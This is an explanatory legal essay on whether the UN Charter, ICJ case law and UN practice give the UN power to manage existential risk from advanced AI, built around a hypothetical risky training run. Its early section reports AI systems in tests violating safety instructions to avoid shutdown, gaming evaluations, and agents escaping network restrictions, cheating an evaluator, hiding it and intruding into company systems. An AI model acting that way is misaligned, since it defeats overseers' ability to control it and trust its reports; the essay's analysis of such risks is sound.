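# Whether the UN has the legal capacity to manage existential risk from advanced AI

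## What the question asks and how the UN works

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 states. Its founding treaty, the Charter of 1945, sets out its purposes and the powers of its main bodies. The drafters had just lived through a world war and wrote mainly about peace, human rights and economic cooperation. Some lawyers, scholars and UN officials now argue that the Charter entitles, or even obliges, the UN to reduce the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors, including systems that could escape human control.

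To judge the claim, suppose a company in a UN member state is about to train an AI system more capable than any before it. Many qualified scientists think there is a 1% chance that the system will escape human control and kill everyone. The company disagrees. Its government has heard the warning but declines to stop the training, and no treaty on AI forbids it. What is the UN legally allowed to do, what is it legally required to do, and what can it do in practice?

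A 1 per cent risk makes this a hard case. With roughly eight billion people alive, it means 80 million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. Yet by the scientists' estimate, there is a 99 per cent chance that the training will not cause a disaster, so a government that allows it will very probably look sensible afterwards.

### Why scientists think advanced AI could be an existential risk

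An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) uses nearly the same definition and distinguishes existential risk from global catastrophic risk, which is one that could plausibly kill a tenth or more of the world's people. The distinction matters here because the UN's own scientific advisers chose the word "catastrophic" in 2026.

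Those advisers are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts appointed by the UN's General Assembly. The central warning of the panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. This gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", the panel wrote, and "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Leading systems were also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results in them, which weakens developers' main tool for finding such behaviour. Maria Ressa, one of the panel's two chairs, went further than the report's wording when she said in the panel's launch statement that the risks "to our species" are too high.

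In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the other chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it has a goal that conflicts with what people intended, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. All three conditions were met together in the summer of 2026. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes how AI agents (systems that act towards a goal with little supervision) got past network restrictions while the developer OpenAI was training and testing them. The agents cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of another company, Hugging Face. No human directed the individual steps, but people did stop the agents. The scientists in the training-run case fear a more capable system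 that nobody can stop and whose goal is incompatible with human survival.

The panel gave no probability or date for severe loss of control, and the estimates individuals have given are personal judgements. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill others. The 1% in the training-run case is therefore an assumption, well below what some researchers believe and above what many sceptics would accept.

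Some critics also dispute the panel's diagnosis of the summer's incident. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined corporate liability, which lawyers already know how to use. If they are right, national courts could deal with much of the problem and the UN's part would shrink. Liability would help less in the training-run case. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, but after an extinction there would be no court to award damages and no company to pay them.

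### Four meanings of "legal capacity"

Lawyers use "legal capacity" in a narrow sense, as did the Charter's drafters. Under Article 104 the UN has, on the territory of each member, "such legal capacity as may be necessary for the exercise of its functions". The article concerns legal personality, which is the status of being able to hold rights and duties, make agreements and bring legal claims. This status lets the UN own buildings, hire staff and sue a supplier who fails to deliver. In the training-run case, the UN could sign a valid contract with a team of engineers to study the new system, but the contract would not give them access to the company's premises.

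To do that, the UN would need competence, meaning the range of subjects that an organisation or one of its organs may lawfully address and the actions it may lawfully take. Legal personality does not confer competence. The Universal Postal Union, a UN agency that coordinates the world's mail, has legal personality and could buy a supercomputer, but it has no competence to regulate what anyone trains on one. The UN's competence is far wider, and lawyers disagree about how far powers not written in the Charter extend it. The government in the training-run case would argue that a domestic company is its own affair. It could cite Article 2(7), which keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except where the Security Council takes enforcement measures. Its opponents would reply that a danger to everyone on Earth is not a domestic matter.

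Each UN body can act only within its mandate, the tasks that a treaty or resolution gives it. The General Assembly, for example, limited the scientific panel to non-military AI and to reports that inform policy without prescribing it. The panel could therefore publish an assessment of the company's new system if the system were civilian, but its mandate would not allow it to order the company to halt the training.

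Whether the UN has a duty to act is a separate question. Under Article 10 of the Charter, the General Assembly *may* discuss any question within the Charter's scope, so it does not breach that article if it fails to discuss the company's system while it is being trained. Anyone who claims that the UN *must* act has to identify a rule that requires action and say whom it binds, because a duty of each member state is not automatically a duty of the UN.

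A body also needs practical capacity, meaning the staff, money, information and political support to use its competence. This can vary widely between regimes with similar aims. The treaties banning chemical and biological weapons are equally binding on states, but Rhodes and Kemp found large differences in capacity when they surveyed them in 2019. The organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban had around 500 staff, an annual budget of about €70 million and a system of inspections. The biological weapons ban had a support unit of three people and no means of checking whether states complied.

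A UN agency can have a decent legal case for governing AI and still lack the political support to do it. Rhodes and Kemp describe an argument that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, could stretch its mandate to cover many AI systems. They thought this was politically unlikely because states had already resisted giving the ITU a larger role in governing the internet.

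### The UN's organs and which of them can bind a state

A binding decision is one that member states are legally obliged to carry out. The UN's organs mostly produce recommendations, which member states have no legal obligation to follow, however large the majority behind them.

| Organ | Who sits in it | What it does | Can it bind states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All 193 members, one vote each | Discusses anything within the Charter's scope; recommends; sets the budget; creates new bodies | Only on internal business, such as members' contributions |
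| Security Council | 15 states, of which China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent and hold vetoes | Responds to threats to international peace | Yes |
| Economic and Social Council | 54 states that the Assembly elects | Commissions studies, drafts treaties, coordinates the agencies | No |
| Secretary-General | One official, head of the UN's staff | Runs the administration; may alert the Security Council to a threat to peace | No |
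| International Court of Justice (ICJ) | 15 judges | Decides disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction; gives advisory opinions to UN bodies | Judgments bind the parties; advisory opinions bind nobody |
| Human Rights Council | 47 states that the Assembly elects | Reviews states' human rights records; appoints investigators | No |
| Specialised agencies | Separate organisations with their own treaties and members, such as the World Health Organization | Each works in one field | Some can, within their field and under their own treaties |

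This leaves few ways to legally oblige the government to halt the training run. The Assembly could call for a halt by 192 votes to one, but its resolution would not legally bind the government. Another state could sue the government before the ICJ if both had accepted the court's jurisdiction over the dispute and the claimant could name a rule that the government was breaking. The Security Council could order a halt. States could also negotiate a new treaty in the Assembly, but it would bind only the states that joined, and this government has shown no wish to join one.

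All of these routes depend on a state acting, because the company is not a member of the UN and does not take orders from it. Even a binding decision would work by obliging a government to use its own law against the company.

According to the scientific panel, the United States accounts for 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China for another 15%, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Both countries hold vetoes in the Security Council, so the government in the training-run case could quite likely block the Council's order by itself.

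### Where the question came from

The idea that existential risks need an international response predates the current alarm about AI. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a research centre at the University of Oxford, urged governments to build international support for reducing such risks, arguing that they typically cross borders and generations. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers*, examined whether the UN was paying attention to these risks.

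Boyd and Wilson went through documents in the UN Digital Library, the organisation's online archive, and sorted the mentions of existential risks by danger. Of 97 mentions, 67 (69%) were about nuclear war. They found little on any other single danger or on existential risks as a category. They concluded that the attention was inadequate and that member states should press for UN action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, much as the UN already dealt with nuclear war and asteroids.

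The count is small and predates nearly all of the UN's work on AI. It also measures attention rather than legal power. A body can have ample power over a subject it rarely mentions, and the UN has talked for decades about nuclear war, the danger that dominated the count, without having the power to settle it.

In their 2019 survey of institutions, Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them. They noted that only a handful of earlier studies had examined whether international law or the UN was fit for the job. For asteroids, a UN committee on outer space sat at the centre of a modest network of space agencies that watched for objects and shared data, and it seemed to work well on the technical side. By contrast, the development of highly capable AI had no direct governance under international law.

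The language of existential risk then entered the UN's publications. Its 2020 Human Development Report included an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, *Existential risks to humanity*. Secretary-General António Guterres discussed the subject in a 2021 report on the UN's future, for which he consulted Ord and other outside experts. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* points out that all the new institutions in the report were proposals for the Assembly to accept or refuse. By 2023 the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council had published a briefing note on hazards with "catastrophic or existential potential", and a later review for the two bodies built on it. None of these publications gave any UN organ a new power, but they made it natural to ask whether the UN already had the power to manage such risks.

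### The argument in numbered premises

Advocates of a UN role put the case in different ways. Laid out in full, it has six premises.

1. The UN may act on a subject that the Charter does not name, if its purposes require it.
2. One of those purposes is to promote human rights, and only the living can enjoy them. The Charter's human rights articles therefore cover human survival.
3. The Charter's promise to "succeeding generations" extends this protection to people not yet born.
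4. States must take measures against a grave and irreversible harm even when its probability is low or in dispute.
5. Preventing extinction is a global public good: a benefit that reaches all countries, that nobody can withhold from any of them, and that one country's use does not diminish. States acting alone supply too little of it, so the task falls to the UN.
6. The UN has an organ, the Security Council, that can order a state to stop a dangerous activity.

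One could conclude that the UN *may* act to reduce existential risk from advanced AI or, more strongly, that it *must* do so.

Premises 1 and 2 would be enough to support the weaker conclusion. So would premises 1 and 5, if supplying global public goods is among the UN's purposes. Refuting the human rights reading would therefore not by itself defeat the conclusion. The scientific panel seems to start from something like premise 5, since it describes the UN as the foremost global forum on cross-border risks of this scale. But the panel, which the UN created, presents that as a premise of its work, not as a finding.

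The stronger conclusion depends on premise 4, which is about states. Even if the government in the training-run case is breaking a duty by letting the company proceed, advocates need a further argument to show that the UN breaks one by failing to act.

Premise 6 is separate because the UN could be entitled, and even obliged, to act without having any organ that can compel a state. It could then only investigate the training run, warn about it and make recommendations. In September 2026, the panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, the system under which states respond together to threats to peace. That suggests a role for the Security Council, but its members would have to decide whether a training run threatens the peace.

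## How far the UN's powers reach beyond the words of the Charter

Delegates signed the Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, twenty days before the first test of an atomic bomb. The Charter does not mention atomic energy, human extinction or AI. Seven months after the signing, the new General Assembly unanimously adopted its first resolution, which was about atomic energy. Members have therefore accepted from the beginning that the UN may act on a subject the Charter does not name, but it is less clear which powers the UN has over such a subject.

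### What the purposes and the preamble can do

Article 1 of the United Nations Charter gives the UN four purposes: to maintain international peace and security, develop friendly relations among nations, achieve cooperation on human rights and on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems, and be a centre where states harmonise their actions.

An AI system that might kill everyone fits this list easily. If a company in one country builds something that could be lethal in all of them, that is an international problem of a humanitarian character. It may also be a matter of peace and security, even if nobody intends a war. Guterres supported that reading in July 2023 in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, where he said that both military and non-military uses of AI could have very serious consequences for peace and included malfunctioning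 systems among the dangers. In September 2025 he warned the Council about the grave risks of unregulated AI, as reported by Mishra (2025) in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*.

However, having a purpose does not give an organization the power to do whatever would serve it. A charity founded to eradicate malaria has no right to enter people's houses and spray them. The drafters of the Charter also separated purposes from powers. Article 24 requires the Security Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes, but other chapters set out its "specific powers". The drafters would hardly have needed to do this if the purposes had carried powers of their own.

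The preamble is an even weaker basis, but Guterres relied on it for a large claim in his 2023 remarks. He said that the Charter's emphasis on protecting succeeding generations "gives us a clear mandate to bring ..." to reduce long-term global risks, and that AI poses such a risk.

The full phrase in the preamble is "to save succeeding generations from the scourge of war", and Guterres left out the reference to war. His policy brief of four months earlier, the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), included it. At the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, he again tied the phrase to war. He also told the summit that its new Declaration on Future Generations committed governments "for the first time" to taking their descendants' interests into account, according to Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations*. If governments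 first made that commitment in 2024, it is hard to read it into the Charter of 1945. A generous reader could answer that the drafters cared about future generations and named war because it was the only thing they had seen destroy one.

Even on the generous reading, a preamble can help settle what a written function covers, but it cannot add a function. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), it is part of the context for interpreting the operative articles. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice considered a preamble that supported broad powers much more strongly than the Charter's does. In the preamble to the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), the member states declare that the health of all peoples is fundamental to peace and security. The judges quoted that line, but they looked for the WHO's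 powers in the 22 functions listed in Article 2 of its constitution and refused to go beyond them.

Guterres claimed broader authority than he needs. The Assembly can bring governments, companies and scientists together under its written powers, without relying on the preamble. He seems to have recognized the limits of that authority, because in the same speech he treated a new UN entity for AI as something for member states to create.

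### Powers that follow from a task

The more serious route to an unwritten power is the doctrine of implied powers, under which an organisation holds the powers its tasks require even if its treaty omits them. The doctrine began after gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in September 1948. The Assembly asked the ICJ whether the UN could bring an international claim against a state responsible for such an injury, both for its own loss and for the loss to the victim or his family. No article of the Charter covered this.

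In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that the UN is a legal person and can bring claims for its own losses. The judges reasoned that states had given the UN organs and special tasks and had promised to assist it, and that it could not do those tasks without legal personality. They also reasoned that the UN could not work if every claim required joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries.

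Whether the UN could claim for the victim's loss was a harder question, because a person's own state traditionally claims for injuries to that person. The Court reasoned that the UN has to send people into dangerous places, and that they will do the job properly only if they can count on the UN's protection. If they had to rely on their own governments instead, they would lose their independence. The Court therefore concluded that the UN had the power to claim for them, because the UN holds powers that the Charter gives it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

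Under that test, the UN has an implied power only if it cannot perform an existing duty without that power. The Court said that a state has every right and duty that international law recognises, whereas the UN's rights and duties depend on its purposes and functions. The majority's test has prevailed over the stricter one proposed by Judge Green Hackworth. He argued in dissent that an implied power must derive from a power the Charter expressly grants, and that the Charter granted none that could support a claim on the victim's behalf.

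To claim an implied power to inspect the company's premises in the training-run case, the UN would have to show that inspection was essential to one of its duties. The best candidate is the Assembly's duty to initiate studies under Article 13. Access to the system would certainly improve a study of it, but it is not essential, since UN bodies write studies every year from what governments and companies choose to tell them. Inspection without consent would also go well beyond the power that the Court recognised in 1949, which did not compel anybody. The UN could protest, negotiate and ask for a tribunal, but the Court noted that no tribunal could hear the claim unless the state concerned agreed.

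### The presumption that the UN acts lawfully

The International Court of Justice read the UN's powers more broadly in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). The General Assembly had sent an emergency force to Egypt after the Suez war of 1956, and the Security Council had sent troops to the Congo in 1960. Some members, including France and the Soviet Union, refused to pay for one or both operations. Opponents of the charges argued that the Charter left peace and security, including the funding, to the Council. A majority of the judges held that the costs were expenses of the UN, which the Assembly could divide among all members under Article 17. They noted that the Council's responsibility for peace was "primary", not exclusive.

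To reach this conclusion, the judges tested the spending against the UN's purposes, which they found "broad indeed" but not unlimited. They added that when the UN takes an action it can justifiably call appropriate for one of its stated purposes, the presumption is that the action is within its powers. A state that disagrees has to show why.

A government that thinks a UN body has exceeded its powers has few places to challenge it. Some of the Charter's drafters wanted to give the International Court of Justice the final say on what the Charter means, but the proposal failed. As the Court noted, each UN body therefore decides, at least initially, what its own powers are. If the General Assembly voted to create and fund a commission on extinction risks from AI, an objecting government would have to argue that the commission served none of the UN's four purposes, and it would probably lose.

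Percy Spender, a judge in the case, warned in a separate opinion that majority rule inside the UN may in practice let an organ act beyond its power. He also denied that repeating an unlawful act could make it a guide to the Charter's meaning. His warning matters for AI because much of the argument for a UN role rests on what UN bodies have said and done. The 2023 policy brief counted nearly 400 Assembly resolutions that mention future generations. These are good evidence that members think the subject belongs at the UN, but they do little to show that members have given the UN any particular power.

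The International Court of Justice also stated limits in its ruling. Members keep their freedom of action on matters they have not entrusted to the UN. Only the Security Council may order coercion. The Assembly may set up bodies to investigate, observe and supervise, but how it uses them "depends on the consent of the State or States concerned". The UN force in Egypt had entered with Egyptian consent. It left when Egypt withdrew that consent in May 1967, and war broke out within weeks.

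Even after the UN won the argument, France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay. In 1964 the Assembly held most of a session without formal votes to avoid deciding whether the defaulters had lost their right to vote.

### Why the Court answered one nuclear question and refused the other

Two requests about nuclear weapons showed that, even after 1962, there were limits on which dangers each UN body could take up. In May 1993 the WHO asked the ICJ whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, in view of the effects on health and the environment. In December 1994 the General Assembly asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. On 8 July 1996 the Court refused the WHO's request by eleven votes to three and answered the Assembly's.

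The WHO had a decent argument, close to the one people now make about AI. A group of its experts had concluded in 1987 that no health service could cope with a nuclear war and that the only treatment was to prevent one. The WHO's members added that prevention required clarity about whether using the weapons was lawful. Extinction likewise can only be prevented, since no one would survive to be treated.

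The International Court of Justice accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take preventive measures to protect people from them. But a bomb has the same effects on health whether or not a state drops it lawfully, so the WHO could do its work without knowing whether the use was lawful. It could take preventive measures only where its listed functions covered them.

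The Court based this on what it called the principle of speciality. Unlike states, international organisations do not have general competence, but have the powers that states gave them to promote particular interests. The WHO could not rely on implied powers either, because its purposes did not necessarily imply a competence to address the legality of weapons. The Court also argued from the design of the UN system, in which the UN has powers of general scope and each specialised agency has powers over one sector. Questions about the use of force and armaments belong to the UN. The judges wrote that the idea of a specialised agency would mean almost nothing if an agency could take up the legality of a weapon merely because the weapon might affect the agency's objectives.

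The WHO's supporters also invoked a presumption of the kind the Court had relied on in 1962. They argued that the Court should presume the request valid because the organisation's members had voted for it by the required majority. The Court replied that following the right procedure cannot make up for a lack of power. The General Assembly had "welcomed" the request, but the Court took this only as political support.

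In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice found that the General Assembly could request an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It cited Article 10 of the Charter, which covers "any questions or any matters" within the Charter's scope, Article 11 on disarmament, and Article 13 on the development of international law. It also noted the Assembly's yearly debates on nuclear weapons and its three special sessions on disarmament. Some states had objected that the Assembly could only make recommendations on the subject, but the Court said this had no bearing on whether it could request an opinion.

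The contrast between the two opinions has limited weight, because they concerned the power to ask the Court a question, and the Charter itself gives the two kinds of body different powers to do so. An agency may ask only about matters within the scope of its activities, while the Assembly may ask about "any legal question". But the Court's reasoning about speciality was general and would apply to an agency that tried to regulate AI.

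Under that reasoning, the WHO may study how AI could help someone make a pathogen and advise hospitals on preparing for it. In 2021 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It even opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, according to *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group. This too was within UNESCO's powers, since it was working in its own field and recommending rather than ordering. But no agency can claim the power to rule on the company's training run on the grounds that extinction would defeat its objectives. Extinction would defeat every agency's objectives, so the argument would give all of them that power. An agency would have to find the power among its own functions, or its members would have to amend its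 treaty.

### What the Assembly may do, and what it did in 1946

The General Assembly does not have this problem, because it can take up nearly any subject. Its limits are on what it can do about a subject.

| Article | What the Assembly may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to members or the Security Council | Members need not follow a recommendation |
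| 11 | Consider principles for keeping the peace, including disarmament; discuss particular cases; alert the Council to dangerous situations | It must refer a case to the Council if the case needs coercive action |
| 13 | Start studies and make recommendations to promote cooperation and develop international law | A study or a recommendation is not itself law |
| 22 | Create the subsidiary bodies it thinks necessary for its work | Those bodies need a state's consent to work on its territory |

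Article 13 is worded as a duty, since it states that the Assembly "shall" initiate studies. This gives advocates of a UN obligation only weak support, because the article leaves the choice of subjects to the Assembly, and nobody could show that the Assembly broke it by studying fisheries instead of AI.

Article 12 of the Charter also bars the Assembly from making recommendations about a situation while the Security Council is exercising its functions over it, unless the Council asks for them. In practice the two bodies have often worked on the same crisis at the same time, and the ICJ accepted that practice in a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory.

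How the General Assembly describes a problem affects how many votes a resolution on it needs. Recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting, which is 129 if all 193 vote. An ordinary resolution on scientific cooperation would then need only 97. Supporters of a resolution on AI therefore have a reason to leave out the word "security", although this would make the resolution sound less urgent.

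The Assembly's first resolution, of 24 January 1946, is the closest precedent for using these powers on a dangerous new technology. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had agreed on the plan in Moscow the month before. The resolution created the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Security Council's members and Canada, and asked it to propose ways to share basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons, and protect states that complied through inspections and other safeguards. The commission could only make proposals, and it reported to the Security Council, which could give it directions on matters of security.

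In June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, put forward a plan that went far beyond anything in the Charter. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. No state could use a veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy the weapons before discussing controls. The veto would stay.

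The commission endorsed most of the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not take effect without a treaty that included the Soviet Union. In 1948 the commission reported that it was deadlocked, and the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving its work. The commission suspended its meetings in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet atomic test, and the Assembly dissolved it in 1952.

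The commission had a sound legal basis throughout, but it failed because neither of the two states that mattered most would accept the risk of going first. A commission on AI would face the same difficulty if the United States and China could not agree on who should stop training, in what order and under whose inspection. States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 by a separate treaty and with far more modest aims.

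### The objection from domestic jurisdiction

The government in the training-run case could still invoke Article 2(7), which protects domestic jurisdiction. It would argue that the company is private, the computers are in the government's own territory, and no treaty limits what anyone trains on them. It might add that the danger will very probably never cross the border.

UN practice gives some support to the reply that a danger to other countries is not a domestic matter. In 1946 India complained to the Assembly about South Africa's laws against people of Indian origin. South Africa answered that its treatment of people living there was a domestic matter, but the Assembly found that the treatment had damaged relations between the two members and called on South Africa to respect its agreements and the Charter. If the Assembly can address how a government treats its own residents, it can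 surely address conduct that risks the lives of people in every other country. Article 14 also supports the reply, because it covers any situation, "regardless of origin", that the Assembly thinks likely to impair the general welfare.

The argument that AI's danger alone takes it outside domestic jurisdiction is legally incomplete. The classic authority is a 1923 opinion of the ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, on nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco. The court held that whether a matter is domestic depends on how international relations have developed, and it looked at whether a state had accepted international obligations on the matter, not at the size of the effects abroad. When a large country raises its interest rates, people lose their jobs on other continents, but hardly anyone thinks this takes monetary policy out of its domestic jurisdiction. Advocates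 would therefore do well to identify a rule too, such as a duty of states to prevent serious harm to one another, and to show that it covers a disputed risk of 1%.

Most of what the Assembly might do does not depend on that point, because Article 2(7) forbids the UN only to "intervene". The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht argued in *International Law and Human Rights* (1950) that the word means dictatorial interference, an attempt to coerce a state. On that view a debate, a study or a recommendation is not intervention, however unwelcome. Some governments have always read the word more broadly, but the Assembly's practice fits the narrow reading, since it has often discussed its members' internal affairs. Article 2(7) would matter more if the Assembly tried to send inspectors into the data centre against the government's will. The government would then be right to object, and it could also rely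 on the ICJ's 1962 ruling on consent.

### What the Assembly could do about the training run

Suppose a worried state brings the company's plan to the General Assembly. The Assembly could put the plan on its agenda and debate it even if the government objected. With enough votes, it could recommend that the government stop the training until independent scientists had examined the system, and it could draw the Security Council's attention to the case.

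The General Assembly could also create a commission under Article 22 and hire engineers to investigate the company. If two-thirds of the members voting approved the budget, the company's home government would owe its share of the cost, even if it had voted against. The commission could interview willing employees, test any version of the system that the company released or lent to it, and publish its findings. It would need the government's permission to enter the data centre or demand the company's records.

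The Assembly could start work on a treaty, or ask the ICJ whether a state that knows of such a risk has a duty to prevent it. The Court took nearly nineteen months to answer the Assembly's question about nuclear weapons, and if it took that long again, the company might well finish the training first.

The Assembly could not order the government to halt the training, and it could not fine the company or authorise anyone to use force. It could recommend that other members stop selling chips to the company. Some might stop, as far as their trade agreements allowed, but the others would be free under the Charter to keep selling.

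## Whether the Charter's human rights articles cover human survival

The Charter mentions human rights in seven places but never lists them. The General Assembly listed them in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Advocates of a UN role in reducing existential risk like the Charter's human rights articles because they are broad and several of them use the word "shall". If human survival is a human rights matter, the UN already has an explicit mandate to work on it, and nobody needs to argue about implied powers.

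### What the articles provide

Under Article 1(3) of the United Nations Charter, one of the organisation's purposes is to achieve cooperation in "promoting and encouraging respect for human rights". Article 55(c), in Chapter IX, makes this purpose a task by providing that the UN "shall promote" universal respect for, and observance of, human rights. In Article 56, all members "pledge themselves to take joint and separate action" with the UN to achieve this. The word "separate" means that each government has to act by itself and cannot simply wait for a joint programme.

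Other articles say who does the work and with what tools.

| Article | Who acts | What they must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | General Assembly | Must start studies and make recommendations to help people realise their rights |
| 60 | General Assembly and, under its authority, the Economic and Social Council | Carry the responsibility for the UN's tasks under Chapter IX |
| 62 | Economic and Social Council | May make recommendations on human rights, draft treaties for the Assembly and call international conferences |
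| 68 | Economic and Social Council | Must set up commissions, including for the promotion of human rights |

In the training-run case, the Economic and Social Council could commission a study of how the new system might affect people's rights, draft a treaty on such systems, and call a conference to negotiate it. It could not order the government to do anything. While delegates in San Francisco were still drafting the Charter, US Secretary of State Edward Stettinius stressed that the Council was "essentially a coordinating and recommendatory agency" and could not interfere in any member's domestic affairs, according to *The Drafting of the Human Rights Provisions of the UN Charter* (1997).

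### The argument for a mandate

The argument from these articles to a mandate on extinction has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The UN has a duty to promote universal respect for human rights.
2. Nobody can enjoy any human right without being alive.
3. Promoting human rights includes preventing events that would end them for everyone.
4. Advanced AI might cause such an event.
5. Reducing that risk therefore falls within the UN's human rights mandate.

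Few would deny that people must be alive to benefit from a free press or a fair trial. The legal difficulties are how much of a duty the UN has, whom else the articles bind, and how broadly a lawyer can interpret the word "promote".

### Whom the articles bind

Article 55 addresses the UN itself. In its official record of practice under that article, the UN reads the words "shall promote" as denoting its "basic functions" and counts human rights among them. According to *Article 56*, a later part of the same record, the Economic and Social Council also referred in 1973 to its own "responsibilities under Articles 55 and 56".

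So the UN has only a weak duty to promote human rights. The Charter does not specify how much promotion is enough or which threats to human rights come first. If the UN spent its human rights budget on prisons and press freedom and nothing on AI, it would still be promoting human rights. A state could not sue the UN at the ICJ over this choice, because only states can be parties to cases there.

Jurists disputed whether the articles also bind the member states. *The International Court of Justice and the Human Rights Clauses* (Schwelb, 1972) describes a large literature on the question from the late 1940s and early 1950s. Lauterpacht thought the articles imposed legal duties on members, while Hans Kelsen, another leading jurist of the time, doubted that they imposed any strict obligation.

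California courts considered the question in the case of Sei Fujii, a Japanese immigrant whom federal law barred from becoming a citizen. California's Alien Land Law therefore barred him from owning land, and when he bought a plot in 1948, a court declared that it had passed to the state. Fujii appealed, relying on the Charter. In 1950 a district court of appeal agreed with him, holding that the land law was "in direct conflict with the plain terms" of the human rights provisions, as Quincy Wright recounts in *National Courts and Human Rights* (1951). The Harvard law professor Manley Hudson disagreed, arguing that the provisions were addressed to governments and legislatures, not to judges, and set a goal for future legislation, according to the Densho Encyclopedia's *Fujii v. California*.

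The Supreme Court of California agreed with Hudson about the Charter in *Sei Fujii v. State of California* (1952). Chief Justice Phil Gibson wrote that the human rights provisions "lack the mandatory quality and definiteness" that would let private persons enforce them in court. He contrasted them with Article 104, on the UN's legal capacity, which he thought the drafters had made definite enough for judges to apply directly. Fujii still won, because the court voted four to three to strike down the land law under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

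The ruling weakens the case for a mandate less than it may seem to. Gibson was deciding whether the provisions were self-executing, meaning that an American court could apply them without a further statute. Schwelb notes that whether they bind states in international law is a separate question. Gibson even wrote that members "have obligated themselves to cooperate" with the UN in promoting human rights. A Californian who feared the training run could not ask a judge to stop it under Article 56, but the US government might still have obligations to other states under that article.

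The ICJ dealt with the international question in its opinion on Namibia. South Africa had governed Namibia, then called South West Africa, under a mandate from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. It had imposed apartheid there. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966. In 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal and asked the Court what legal consequences this had for states.

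South Africa offered evidence that its policy served the inhabitants' welfare. The International Court of Justice (1971) said it did not need this evidence, because South Africa's laws and decrees were on the public record and its intentions were irrelevant. Under the Charter, South Africa "had pledged itself to observe and respect" human rights without distinction as to race. The Court found that enforcing racial distinctions that denied fundamental rights was "a flagrant violation of the purposes and principles of the Charter". South Africa had not joined the UN's treaty against racial discrimination, so the Court based this finding on the Charter itself.

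The government in the training-run case would have a weak argument if it relied on the judges' description of the pledge as applying "in a territory having an international status". Namibia had that status and an ordinary data centre does not, but Article 56 has no territorial limit. Schwelb also cites a 1961 Assembly resolution that called the racial policies South Africa applied at home a flagrant violation of the Charter and inconsistent with a member's obligations.

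The government would have a stronger argument if it relied on the factual differences between the cases. Apartheid was official policy, nobody disputed what it consisted of, and its laws were certain to segregate people by race. In the training-run case, a private company is acting, and the entire dispute is about evidence. The Namibia opinion shows that a state can break its Charter pledge by denying people their rights, but not that a state breaks it by tolerating a disputed 1% chance that someone else will.

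Article 56 more clearly requires cooperation. In a 1970 declaration, the Assembly proclaimed that members "have the duty to take joint and separate action" with the UN. According to Global Issues' *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2025), the ICJ held in October 2025, by ten votes to one, that Israel must cooperate in good faith with the UN and give it "every assistance in any action it takes" under the Charter. That wording comes from Article 2(5), which applies to every member. However, Israel was an occupying power, and the dispute concerned aid to people in territory that was not its own. The opinion's treatment of the general duty to cooperate set off a debate, according to the legal forum Just Security.

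If the duty applies broadly, a government that ignored every question from a UN study of the training run would have a weak legal defence, but it would still not have to let inspectors in. Stettinius assured President Truman in 1945 that Article 56 left states "their right to order their national affairs according to their own best ability", and delegates from other countries said the same during the drafting.

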